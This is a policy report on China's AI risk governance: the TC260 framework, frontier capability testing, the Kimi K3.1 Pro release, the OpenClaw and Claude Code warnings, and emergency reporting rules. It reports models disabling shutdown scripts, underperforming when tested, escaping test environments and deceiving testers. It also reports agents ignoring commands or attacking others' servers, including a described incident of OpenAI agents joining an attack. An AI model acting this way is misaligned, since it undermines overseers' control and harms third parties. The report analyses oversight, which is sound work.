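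The committee also grades risks by the setting in which a system is used, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. A model translating menus would carry less risk than the same model running a power station, and a more capable model would carry more risk than a weaker one doing the same job. Grading by intelligence gives regulators a reason to examine a frontier model before it has many users. Without that criterion, they could overlook a new model that a small company had just finished training.

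TC260 is now quite specific about loss of control. It warns that models may acquire system permissions without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It refers to reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The committee adds in its preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of this will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

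Hacking has its own category. TC260 expects AI to let people with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving orders in ordinary language. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task might attack a system without being told to. It notes that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open models, and that the developer can't repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules.

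In version 3.0, under the principle "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", TC260 wants China to build laws and regulations, technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". The safety reading therefore has better support here than in the October guidelines, which the Central Committee and the State Council published 25 days later with the older wording. But TC260 also lists foreign export controls and chip supply cutoffs among the inherent risks, so its idea of *anquan* also includes technological independence.

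TC260 has made less progress on what to do about catastrophic risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes the committee's call for "consensus-based guidelines" on these risks, and notes that the committee recognised the risks of people using AI to make weapons of mass destruction and of AI escaping control. In version 3.0, TC260 still only asks people to study such guidelines.

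Companies don't have to follow the framework, but Wen described it to CCTV as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company, which gives the company a reason to comply. Regulators can use it this way only if someone measures the model, and the filing procedure doesn't require measurements of hacking, deception or self-replication.

### Who tests for dangerous capabilities

The most developed Chinese testing of this kind comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. With Concordia AI, it set "yellow lines" (early signs of danger) and "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes). A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can go ahead with ordinary precautions. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a red line should not be released or perhaps even developed further.

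In its first round of tests, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line and none had reached the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were in that zone for self-replication or strategic deception. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests, which couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for those risks.

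The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers hacking, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. The researchers made the hacking scenarios more complex and tested how well one language model can persuade another. They also studied agents that add to their own memory and tools as they work, since these agents may come to differ from the versions their developers tested. The five areas do not include the biological and chemical risks in the 2025 report. In July 2026 the laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the framework behind the tests.

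These results become outdated quickly. No model had reached the yellow line for hacking in summer 2025, but models have become much better at hacking since then, so a result from that time gives little information about a model from October 2026.

Concordia AI built its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform because companies' own assessments follow no common standard and outsiders' occasional tests don't track changes over time. The platform follows models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The platform is the closest thing in China to technology monitoring that repeatedly measures what models can do. As a private organisation, Concordia AI can publish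 a worrying result but can't order a developer to act on it.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of frontier risk tests from researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and several partner institutions. Concordia AI reported that a state-affiliated think tank tested AI coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Chinese evaluators, some of whom work close to the government, can evidently find such problems.

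The main Chinese test results are published by separate organisations, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, rather than by the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions launched the association at the Paris summit in February 2025 and, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its British and American counterparts test models and publish results under their own names.

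Good testing is also getting harder, as CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, noted in the foreword to its January 2026 report on AI safety. The behaviour TC260 describes, in which a model deliberately does worse when it detects a test, is a particular problem for monitoring. Testers who don't notice it may put a model in the green zone because it concealed what it could do.

Open weights create another difficulty, because testers have to consider versions of the model that don't exist yet. Tse and colleagues advise developers to attack their own model before release by retraining it for harmful purposes, editing its weights or altering its internal signals as it runs. This gives an estimate of what a capable attacker could get out of the model. They also recommend lower danger thresholds than for closed models, and new tests after any important change to the training data, training method, tools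 or form of release.

Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes for direct monitoring after a model is released. Developers could look for patterns of abuse on similar closed models, examine modified versions that people share publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that none of these gives a developer the visibility it has over use of its own API.

The guidelines are advisory, and Z.AI helped write them. That is a good sign that at least one major Chinese developer finds them workable, but it is also a reason for some caution in using Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as the example of good practice. The company gave vetted security partners access first, then opened the model to more users, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws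 in software, and that the model became highly capable of it. The precautions were sensible, but Z.AI itself decided which partners to trust, how long to wait and when the model was safe enough.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026, two weeks after the leadership published its guidelines, the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model was immediately available in Moonshot's apps and through its API, and the company said it would publish the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

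Moonshot measured the effect with its own tasks, which require a model to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of them, and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3, the predecessor from July, had solved 33.3%.

Moonshot deserves credit for measuring the danger, reducing it and publishing the figures. But the reduction was small: without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points in about three months, and the cuts offset only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The released model solves more than twice as many of these tasks as its predecessor.

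A reasonable defence of the release is that K3.1 Pro may have added little risk. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, had scored 85.7% on the same tasks, and the best closed models were ahead of both. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release partly by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. But every developer can defend a release by pointing to the one before, and Tse and colleagues also warn that a series of small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

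A monitoring system would have had several chances to measure the model, the first during training. The version that scored 90.5% was internal, so no filing duty applied, but a rule on internal models could have required Moonshot to report the score. An evaluator could then have repeated the test independently, asked how the company chose the material to remove, and checked whether 81% was low enough for an open release.

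The launch on 23 October was the next opportunity. From then on, the filing rules covered the public chatbot in China, but checking it for the 31 risks wouldn't have revealed the hacking score. Until the weights came out, people could use the model only through Moonshot, which could still have limited or withdrawn it. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures during that time. A regulator with access to the weights could have done so, and could have delayed their release if the results were bad.

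The most useful test would have been to give the published model the kind of training that Moonshot left out. Maier explains that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the first, largest stage of training one of the most durable defences, because the model then never learns the material. Filtering only the later training can't remove what the base has already learned. A skilled team could add the missing training, and the 90.5% score roughly indicates what the model might then get. Retraining a model of nearly three trillion parameters takes a great deal of computing power, so few groups could do it, but any group that succeeded could share its version with everyone.

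Once a model's weights are public, a monitoring system can only track what people do with the copies, for example by looking for modified versions on public sites and checking attacks for signs that the model was used.

Kimi K3's release in July shows that outsiders can test a model before its weights are published. According to Forkast (2026), the British and American government AI safety institutes tested K3 and published a joint assessment four days before the weights were due. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% on a test called ExploitBench, against 24% for Z.AI's older GLM-5.2. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing on the target, which K3 didn't do in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. The institutes also found that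 K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

The security company Irregular's findings on the same model are more worrying. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be bad at breaking into a system but good at extending access it already has. Because results can differ this way, a regulator shouldn't rely on one score, especially one from the developer's own test.

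The British and American institutes had no power over a release in Beijing, and Moonshot published K3 anyway. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* presented the model as a local success and anticipated the release of its weights. A city government that is understandably proud of its companies would be an unlikely choice to decide whether one of them should delay a release.

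K3.1 Pro also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. An evaluator who tested K3 in July could have correctly found its hacking skills modest, but anyone relying on that result in October would have badly underestimated K3.1 Pro, which has the same base model. A yearly test, or one run only when a company builds a new base model, would have missed the change.

### What would settle the question

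The clearest evidence that technology monitoring covers frontier models would be a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model or publishing its weights. The rule would have to name those capabilities, such as hacking, helping with biological weapons and evading human control, and set the test result at which a developer must stop and wait for a decision. TC260's categories and the Shanghai laboratory's yellow and red lines already provide much of what the rule would need. The CAC could add the tests to the filing procedure that companies already know.

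Such a rule would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, which a duty based on public launch would miss. Regulators could cover them by requiring a company to report when a model passes a certain capability score during training, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Chinese regulators may be reluctant to do this, since it would slow down the research that the leadership wants to speed up.

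Who runs the tests is almost as important. If developers choose the test, run it and report the score, the regulator will know no more than Moonshot's readers knew in October. An independent evaluator with the weights and permission to retrain the model could discover what an attacker would find.

Cheung and Wang expect a security review of open models. The review would support the safety reading if reviewers ask developers for hacking and biology results. It would support the control reading if they mostly ask for more political test questions, real-name registration and logs, even if its official name includes the word *anquan*.

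A single case could be more informative than any of these documents. If a Chinese regulator delayed the release of a popular open model because of the harm it could do to computer networks, and the developer complied, the monitoring would have reached a frontier model early enough to affect its release.

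## Whether risk warnings change what companies and users do

China already has a system for warning people about software flaws, and officials used it heavily in early 2026 for an AI agent called OpenClaw. State banks and government offices restricted the agent within days. But several local governments kept paying companies to use it, and its popularity faded later in the year mainly because it was expensive and difficult to use.

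### How a warning travels

The National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) has a chapter headed "Monitoring, Early Warning and Emergency Response", almost the same list as in the October guidelines. The chapter covers computer networks in general, but the legislature also asked for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks in article 20 of the law. MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security set out the procedure for software flaws in rules issued in July 2021, which the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021) summarise in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*.

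If a student discovers that strangers can read users' files through a Chinese company's AI assistant, the student can tell the company or report the flaw to one of four official platforms. MIIT runs the one usually called the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB). The others belong to a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security, a state centre that evaluates information security, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. CNCERT is under the CAC, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026).

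The company has to check the report immediately, file the flaw with MIIT's platform within two days, and fix it promptly. If users need to act, such as by installing an update, the company has to tell them how. A company that refuses to make corrections, or whose neglect has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, which is very little for a large developer. A hospital that runs the assistant on its network also has to repair flaws it discovers, and operators of critical infrastructure can be fined up to a million yuan.

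The student also mustn't publish the flaw before the company has dealt with it, unless the company takes part in a joint assessment and the two ministries handle publication. The student mustn't exaggerate the danger, or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the company that makes the product. The flaw is kept secret because attackers would also learn of it from an early warning. In the meantime, users keep running the assistant without knowing that strangers can access their files.

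CNCERT passes many flaws directly to the organisations concerned. In one week of January 2025, its vulnerability platform received reports of 6,039 flaws affecting Party and government bodies, companies and public institutions, according to the platform's weekly bulletin. The platform had CNCERT's local branches check and handle 557 cases at important local bodies, and worked with the emergency team for education on another 27 at universities and research institutes. It sent one case to banks, insurers, energy companies and similar organisations.

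The law and the 2021 rules require flaws to be repaired whether or not anyone publishes a warning. Most public warnings are only advice. Those from the Ministry of State Security aren't orders either, though a Chinese company would be unwise to ignore them. An order to make corrections is binding, and the CAC can follow a warning with such an order to a service it regulates. A bank's internal notice is also binding on its employees.

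### The warnings about OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under an earlier name. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps to answer email, manage files or book restaurants. These tasks require wide access to the machine, so anyone who takes over the agent can reach the user's files and accounts. The security company Censys reported in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of installations visible on the internet grew from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week in late January 2026.

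According to Devdiscourse's *Security Alert* (2026), MIIT first warned on 5 February that default or poor settings could leave systems open to attack. By March, warnings were coming much faster. On 10 March, CNCERT called the agent's default security settings "extremely fragile", China Daily (2026) reported. TechNode (2026) adds that CNCERT warned of stolen passwords, deleted data and malicious plug-ins.

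The NVDB published "six dos and six don'ts" the next day. According to the full text in People's Daily, the platform had worked on them with agent providers, security companies and the operators of other vulnerability platforms. They cover office work, software development, personal assistance and financial trading. For example, a trading agent with no built-in way to halt it might lose control and place orders repeatedly. The NVDB advised installing the latest official version, keeping the agent off the public internet, giving it as few permissions as possible, and having a person approve important actions such as deleting files or sending data. The title calls this advice "suggestions" (*jianyi*, 建议).

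On 12 March a national research centre for industrial information security warned factories that the OpenClaw agent might ignore an operator's legitimate commands and stop a production line. The centre also advised against any direct connection to industrial control networks, according to the notice reproduced in Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026).

On 13 March, in an alert carried by CCTV News, the police ministry's notification centre counted more than 200,000 active OpenClaw systems on the internet worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China. It put the share exposed to the public internet as high as 85%. It also recorded 258 disclosed flaws and reported malicious code in 336 of 3,016 plug-ins in the agent's online marketplace. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that CNCERT and an industry association followed on 22 March with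 separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers.

The risks behind these warnings were real. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gave a similar warning in May in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). Even Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, accidentally put a private encryption key in the installation package of its own OpenClaw product, which could have let attackers intercept users' communications (OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026)).

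The 2021 rules are hard to apply to OpenClaw because their main duties fall on a product's provider, which here was a foreign open-source project. Chinese companies that sell their own versions look much more like providers. Businesses that run the agent on their networks have to deal with the flaws they find, but people who run it at home have received only advice.

### Who acted on the warnings

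State employers reacted fastest. Bloomberg reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices about OpenClaw (*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, carried by The Star, 2026). Some banned it from office computers and from personal phones on the company's network, while others required approval before use. Several told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal.

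These notices did more than the public warnings because employees had to obey them. But they are weak evidence that the public warnings worked. Bloomberg's anonymous sources had seen notices from "recent days", so some probably went out before CNCERT's alert, and both may have come from the same official worry.

Universities passed the advice on. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* added a warning about strangers on social media who charged to install OpenClaw and might leave a back door in the computer, a danger students were likely to meet. The notice doesn't show how many students followed the advice.

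Technology companies kept selling products based on OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, ByteDance's cloud business, JD.com and Baidu had all embraced OpenClaw or a spin-off. The Chinese versions run on a Chinese language model and keep data on domestic servers or the user's machine. Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments* suggests this should address many of Beijing's worries about data. It doesn't protect users from a malicious plug-in or an agent with permission to delete everything.

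Local governments went further and offered money. Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft support plan on 7 March, a month after MIIT's first warning. Longgang District Government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026) would cover 40% of what a company spent on OpenClaw agents, up to 2 million yuan a year. It also offered free installation, and prizes for good uses in fields including healthcare and government. The district gave AI Plus as one of its reasons and attached no security conditions to the money.

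The district kept promoting OpenClaw as the warnings multiplied. On 14 March, the day after the notification centre's alert, it held an "OpenClaw conference" where Moonshot engineers installed the agent for visitors for free. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) found that five other districts and high-tech zones had released similar drafts within about a week. Cheng thinks they were competing over how many agents ran on their territory and how much computing power those agents used. If so, a warning that persuaded companies to switch agents off would have lowered a district's figures on both measures.

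An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many local governments were following a trend, and that "you have to talk about AI all the time" to avoid seeming behind.

All this supports the view that local officials were pursuing growth. They could cite a national programme, were competing with rivals and faced no penalty for ignoring security advice. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* notes that they had begun to present OpenClaw as a driver of new quality productive forces, and that the central authorities seemed to be tacitly allowing the experiments.

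The districts have a fair defence. The central agencies had asked the public to use OpenClaw more carefully, not to stop using it. Free installation by a competent engineer is probably safer than paying a stranger to do it, and the grants were still drafts. Cheng adds that Beijing and Shanghai offered no OpenClaw incentives in that period. The warnings also give little support to the view that they were about control, since they dealt almost entirely with hacking, leaked data and agents that didn't follow instructions, and hardly mentioned political content.

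By April, some people who had charged to install OpenClaw were charging to remove it or to recover files it had deleted, according to the Taipei Times (2026). By September the craze was over. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a Chinese technology outlet that blamed difficult setup and high running costs. The warnings may have put some people off, but cost seems to have mattered more.

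### The alert on Claude Code

A second case was simpler to fix but more politically complicated. On 8 July 2026, the NVDB warned that Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, could send users' locations and identifying information to a remote server without their consent. Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, reports that the NVDB named the affected versions and told developers to uninstall them or upgrade immediately.

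The warning had a factual basis, since Anthropic had confirmed the week before that it had hidden code in the product to track users' locations. The code was meant to stop illicit "distillation", in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. The company also pointed out that people in China weren't supposed to be using Claude Code.

The NVDB's warning came late, however. The affected versions dated from April to late June, and specialist media had already reported the problem. *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that Alibaba had told its staff a week before the warning that it would ban the tool. So at least one of the country's largest technology companies acted on the news without waiting for the official warning.

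*China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) discusses the alert alongside US House committees' investigations into American companies that use Chinese models. A warning can be accurate and politically convenient. But if officials seem more willing to warn about foreign products than Chinese ones, developers may start to treat the alerts as trade policy and pay less attention to later ones.

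### Warnings about what a model can do

The Claude Code alert had everything the established channel requires: a product, a list of versions, a fault and a remedy. A warning that a new model has become very good at hacking has almost none of these. The model may be working exactly as its developer intended, in which case there is nothing to patch. The people in danger are also often not its users. For example, a hospital needs the warning if a criminal could use the model to break into its systems, but it may never have heard of the model.

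The 2021 rules require a company to report flaws in its own product, but not to report that the product can find and exploit flaws in other people's. Moonshot could therefore choose whether to publish its October measurement of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The police ministry's centre and the industrial research centre came closest to a capability warning in March, when they said that OpenClaw might exceed its permissions and ignore instructions. They were warning about an agent that doesn't work as intended, which is a different problem from a model that is good at dangerous tasks.

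China has parts of a channel for warnings about AI capabilities, such as published test results and the China AI Safety and Development Association's plan for warning thresholds. But it has no rule specifying which office must receive a worrying result, how quickly that office must check it, and whom it must then tell.

The existing platforms might notice a more capable model indirectly, if they suddenly received far more reports of flaws than usual. That would be useful, but by then someone, possibly an attacker, would already be using the model to find flaws. Under the secrecy rules, an evaluator who shows that a model can break into real systems may also have to withhold the most convincing evidence, because it consists of unrepaired flaws.

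### False alarms and missed dangers

The security company QiAnXin counted 23,351 new flaws in the first half of 2025, about 129 a day, and rated 43.5% of them high-risk (*2025年中网络安全漏洞威胁态势研究报告*, 2025). No hospital's computer department can respond to so many, so an agency has to decide which ones justify a warning. Warning too often wastes people's time and makes them stop listening, but people get hurt if the agency warns too rarely.

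An invented example shows how the two costs interact. An agency receives 1,020 reports a year, of which 20 concern real dangers. Each false alarm costs the people who respond to it a total of 200,000 yuan, and each real danger that nobody acts on costs 20 million yuan.

With a low threshold for warning, the agency catches 18 of the 20 real dangers and issues 100 false alarms. The false alarms cost 20 million yuan and the two missed dangers cost 40 million, for a total of 60 million. With a high threshold, it issues only 20 false alarms but catches only 14 of the real dangers, and the total rises to 124 million. The low threshold therefore costs less than half as much, provided that everyone responds to the warnings.

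But under the low threshold only 18 of 118 warnings are real, about 15%, and people who have responded to five false alarms in a row may ignore the next warning. If they ignore half the warnings at random, the total cost rises to 230 million yuan. People must act on more than about 81% of warnings for the low threshold to cost less than a high one that everybody obeys.

An agency can improve on both thresholds by making warnings easier to follow. The NVDB did this reasonably well with OpenClaw, because a user could install an update or close an internet connection without giving up the agent. A capability warning is harder to follow. A bank can't do much with a warning that AI hacking is improving, but if the warning specifies which kind of old software the latest models can now break into, the bank can repair that software first.

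### Reputation and purchasing

Officials could reply that a warning doesn't need legal force, because companies care about their reputations and government contracts. The state banks are good evidence for this, because they are large customers, and a supplier that wants to sell them an agent now has a reason to build in approval steps, logs and limited permissions. Alibaba's ban on Claude Code shows that a private company can react the same way without an order.

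Purchasing has less effect on products for the public, because a supplier can sell a safe version to banks and an unsafe one to everyone else. Reputation also works slowly. Shares in MiniMax, which had launched its own agent built on OpenClaw, rose nearly 640% in the two months to 11 March, while officials were warning about the technology. Qihoo 360 is a security company, so few companies had a stronger reason to be careful, but it still shipped the key.

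The argument would be stronger if governments based their purchases and subsidies on the warnings. Longgang instead offered to pay for agents without asking how companies would secure them. One sentence in its plan making payment conditional on following the NVDB's advice would have given companies a financial reason to comply, without any new law.

### What success would look like

Response times would be a better measure of success than the number of warnings, since an agency can always publish more warnings. MIIT responded quickly to OpenClaw, warning on 5 February after Censys recorded its sudden growth in the last week of January. CNCERT's platform already counts the cases it passes on, and it could also publish how many days the recipients took to fix them, with separate figures for banks, hospitals and local governments.

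Another measure is the number of systems still open to attack. The notification centre's March 2026 figures could serve as a baseline if the centre repeated the count in the same way. Comparing different organisations' figures is risky. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on AI agents, cites about 500,000 internet-facing OpenClaw systems worldwide, more than twice the centre's figure, but the two counts may have used different methods.

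Anyone counting exposed systems would also have to separate owners who fixed the problem from those who lost interest. If 8,500 of 10,000 systems are exposed and half of all owners give up the agent, the number exposed falls to about 4,250 even though nobody has made a system safer. A successful warning should reduce the share of remaining systems that are exposed, which in this example would still be 85%.

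A warning about a model's dangerous capabilities would succeed if defenders heard it while they could still prepare. Kimi K3.1 Pro was announced twelve days before the deadline for releasing its weights. A working warning system would have used that time to tell banks, hospitals and power companies which weaknesses the model could exploit, and then checked how many had fixed them before anyone could download the model.

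## Whether emergency response can stop a failing AI system

A developer can switch off an AI service that runs on its own servers, and Chinese officials could use general emergency rules to make it do so. These rules mainly cover computer networks, data and online content. They are much less useful when AI agents act against other organisations without permission, and almost useless once people have downloaded a model and run it themselves. By early December 2026, no central agency appeared to have published an emergency plan for AI or reported a national AI drill.

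### AI in the national emergency plan

In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan (国家突发事件总体应急预案), replacing arrangements from 2005. It guides emergency work nationwide, and ministries and local governments write more detailed plans under it. "AI safety" (人工智能安全) appears in it once, at the end of a long list of things officials should monitor. The list also covers weather, rivers, earthquakes, infectious diseases, food and medicines, unusual financial movements, and network data. The leadership therefore already regarded AI as a hazard worth watching two months before Xi asked for the three systems.

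The plan's list of emergencies does not include AI. It has the same four types as the Emergency Response Law (revised in June 2024): natural disasters, accidents, public health events, and threats to public order such as terrorism and unrest. An AI failure would probably count as an accident, because that type includes cybersecurity, network data and information security incidents. But if a model recommended dangerous doses to thousands of patients, that would look more like a public health event, and a market crash caused by a model might count as a threat to public order, which includes financial incidents.

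The type of emergency affects who coordinates the response. The National Health Commission is responsible for health emergencies and the Ministry of Public Security for major threats to public order. The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission coordinates the response to cyber, data and information security incidents. It is a Party body, and is the same organisation as the CAC under another name. An AI failure that affected hospitals, banks and computer networks at once could involve all three.

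Accidents have four levels of severity: ordinary, relatively major, major and especially major. Counties normally take command of ordinary emergencies, cities of relatively major ones, and provinces of the two highest levels. The central leadership can set up a national command body when necessary. Public warnings also have four levels, from blue to red, and so does the national response, but a specialised plan has to set the conditions for starting each level of response.

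One specialised plan is MIIT's trial plan for data security incidents in industry and information technology. It covers incidents in which someone alters, destroys, leaks, or illegally obtains or uses data. An annex sets out the four levels, and MIIT's leading group on cybersecurity is in charge. The plan would apply if an AI agent stole a factory's designs, but it might not if the agent stopped the production line and left the data alone.

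The national plan requires the authorities that lead each type of emergency plan to hold regular drills, and officials who neglect this can face punishment. Without a specialised plan for AI, it is hard to say which official would be at fault if no AI drill were ever held. The emergency services have shown small signs of interest. The Ministry of Emergency Management's big data centre and CNCERT helped write TC260's January 2026 draft guide on the safe use of AI, alongside banks, health officials and technology companies.

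Xi has been much more specific about other emergencies. At a Politburo study session he led on natural disasters in April 2026, he asked for better command mechanisms, regional rescue centres, more supplies and a national rescue force, and criticised officials who put development ahead of safety. The translation in CSIS's *At the 25th Collective Study Session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) does not mention AI. In his published remarks on AI, he has asked for "emergency response" without saying what it should include.

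### How quickly operators have to report

The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. The Cybersecurity Law and related legislation already required reporting, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). The CAC mainly added a chain of command and a timetable. According to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (2025), the rules apply to high-risk incidents and to both foreign and Chinese companies.

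The definition of an incident is broad enough to include many AI failures. In the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) translation, an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and negatively affects the nation, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human action, or a software or hardware defect. The CAC set out the deadlines in an official Q&A that the news site Huanqiu reprinted.

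| Operator | First report goes to | Deadline | Next step for major and especially major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure, such as a power grid's control system | The authority that protects the sector, and the police | 1 hour | The authority tells the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central Party and government departments and the units directly under them | The department's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
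| All other network operators | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The provincial office tells the CAC within 1 hour and informs other provincial departments |

Operators must also tell the police if they suspect a crime, and follow any extra rules for their industry. Anyone can report an incident through the national hotline, 12387, or the hotline's website and WeChat service. The CAC promises heavier penalties if an operator causes serious harm by concealing an incident or reporting it late, falsely or incompletely. It may reduce or waive the penalty if the operator had taken reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time. This gives companies some reason to admit that their software caused an accident, although those that expect nobody to find out may still keep quiet.

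Under the two steps, news of a major incident can lawfully take an hour and a half to reach the CAC from critical infrastructure, three hours from a central department and five hours from an ordinary company. In five hours, 300 AI agents each trying one password every ten seconds would make 540,000 attempts. The people running the agents therefore have to stop them without waiting for instructions.

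### TC260's guide for generative AI services

TC260 has also issued advice specifically for AI services, *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), as China Law & Practice translates the title. The full title refers to security emergencies in generative AI services. The committee issued the guidelines on 15 September 2025, after a public consultation on a draft the previous December that lasted less than two weeks. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide* describes the draft as help for providers in preparing for and managing incidents.

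MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) identifies ten categories of incident, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. Severity depends on factors such as the importance of the affected service and data and the size of business losses. The classification comes from GB/T 20986-2023, a national standard for ordinary cybersecurity incidents, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). The CAC based its four levels on the same standard, so a company should be able to use one assessment for both.

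The response has four stages: preparation, monitoring and early warning, handling, and review and improvement. Suppose a chatbot starts showing users other people's conversations. A prepared company already has staff on call and an earlier version of the chatbot to restore. Monitoring alerts the staff to the leak, and they take the chatbot offline and tell the authorities. Afterwards they find the cause and change the procedure. The advice is sensible and closely matches the three systems in the October guidelines, with a review added at the end.

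Trivium China's note calls the guide a "content control standard" in its headline and also mentions AI-generated misinformation and cyberattacks. The label supports the view that the guide is about control, but it's too narrow for a document that also covers data leaks and hacking. A more serious problem for AI safety is that a standard made for ordinary cybersecurity incidents has no obvious place for an AI agent that does something nobody asked for. Staff would have to classify the agent's behaviour as a cyberattack, a technical fault or something else.

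The guide is advisory, but providers of public AI services have a legal duty to act. Under Article 14 of the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content or misuse must promptly stop generating the content, correct the problem and inform the authorities, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). "Promptly" leaves the provider some discretion over timing.

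### Agents on other organisations' servers

Suppose a software company in Hangzhou sets 300 AI agents to test its own products overnight. The agents find passwords in an old file and use them to log in to servers belonging to a parcel company in Shanghai, a research institute directly under a ministry in Beijing, and an electricity company whose control system is critical infrastructure. They change settings at all three, and some of the electricity company's monitoring screens go blank. Nobody told the agents to do this. Something similar happened in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August report by the independent evaluator METR.

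All three victims notice the incident at 2 a.m. The electricity company must tell the authority for its sector and the police by 3 a.m., and if the incident is major, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security should know by 3.30 a.m. The institute has until 4 a.m. to tell its ministry's cyberspace office, which then has another hour to tell the CAC if the incident is major. The parcel company has until 6 a.m. to tell the Shanghai cyberspace office, so the CAC might not hear from Shanghai until 7 a.m. All three would probably call the police, because the incident looks like a burglary to them.

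The Hangzhou company's duty is less clear. It runs a network in China and its software has caused harm, so it appears to fall under the CAC's rules and should report to the Zhejiang cyberspace office within four hours. But the duty applies to operators that have suffered an incident, and the company's own network is working normally, so its lawyers could argue that only another organisation has suffered one. The broader national emergency plan requires the organisation involved in an emergency to control the situation at once and report truthfully to the local authorities. A cautious company would report under both, if only to qualify for lenient treatment.

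The AI-specific rules hardly help here. The 2023 measures exempt AI that a company uses only internally, and TC260's guide covers services. Neither therefore applies to the owner of an agent that never interacts with the public, even if the agent damages other people's computers.

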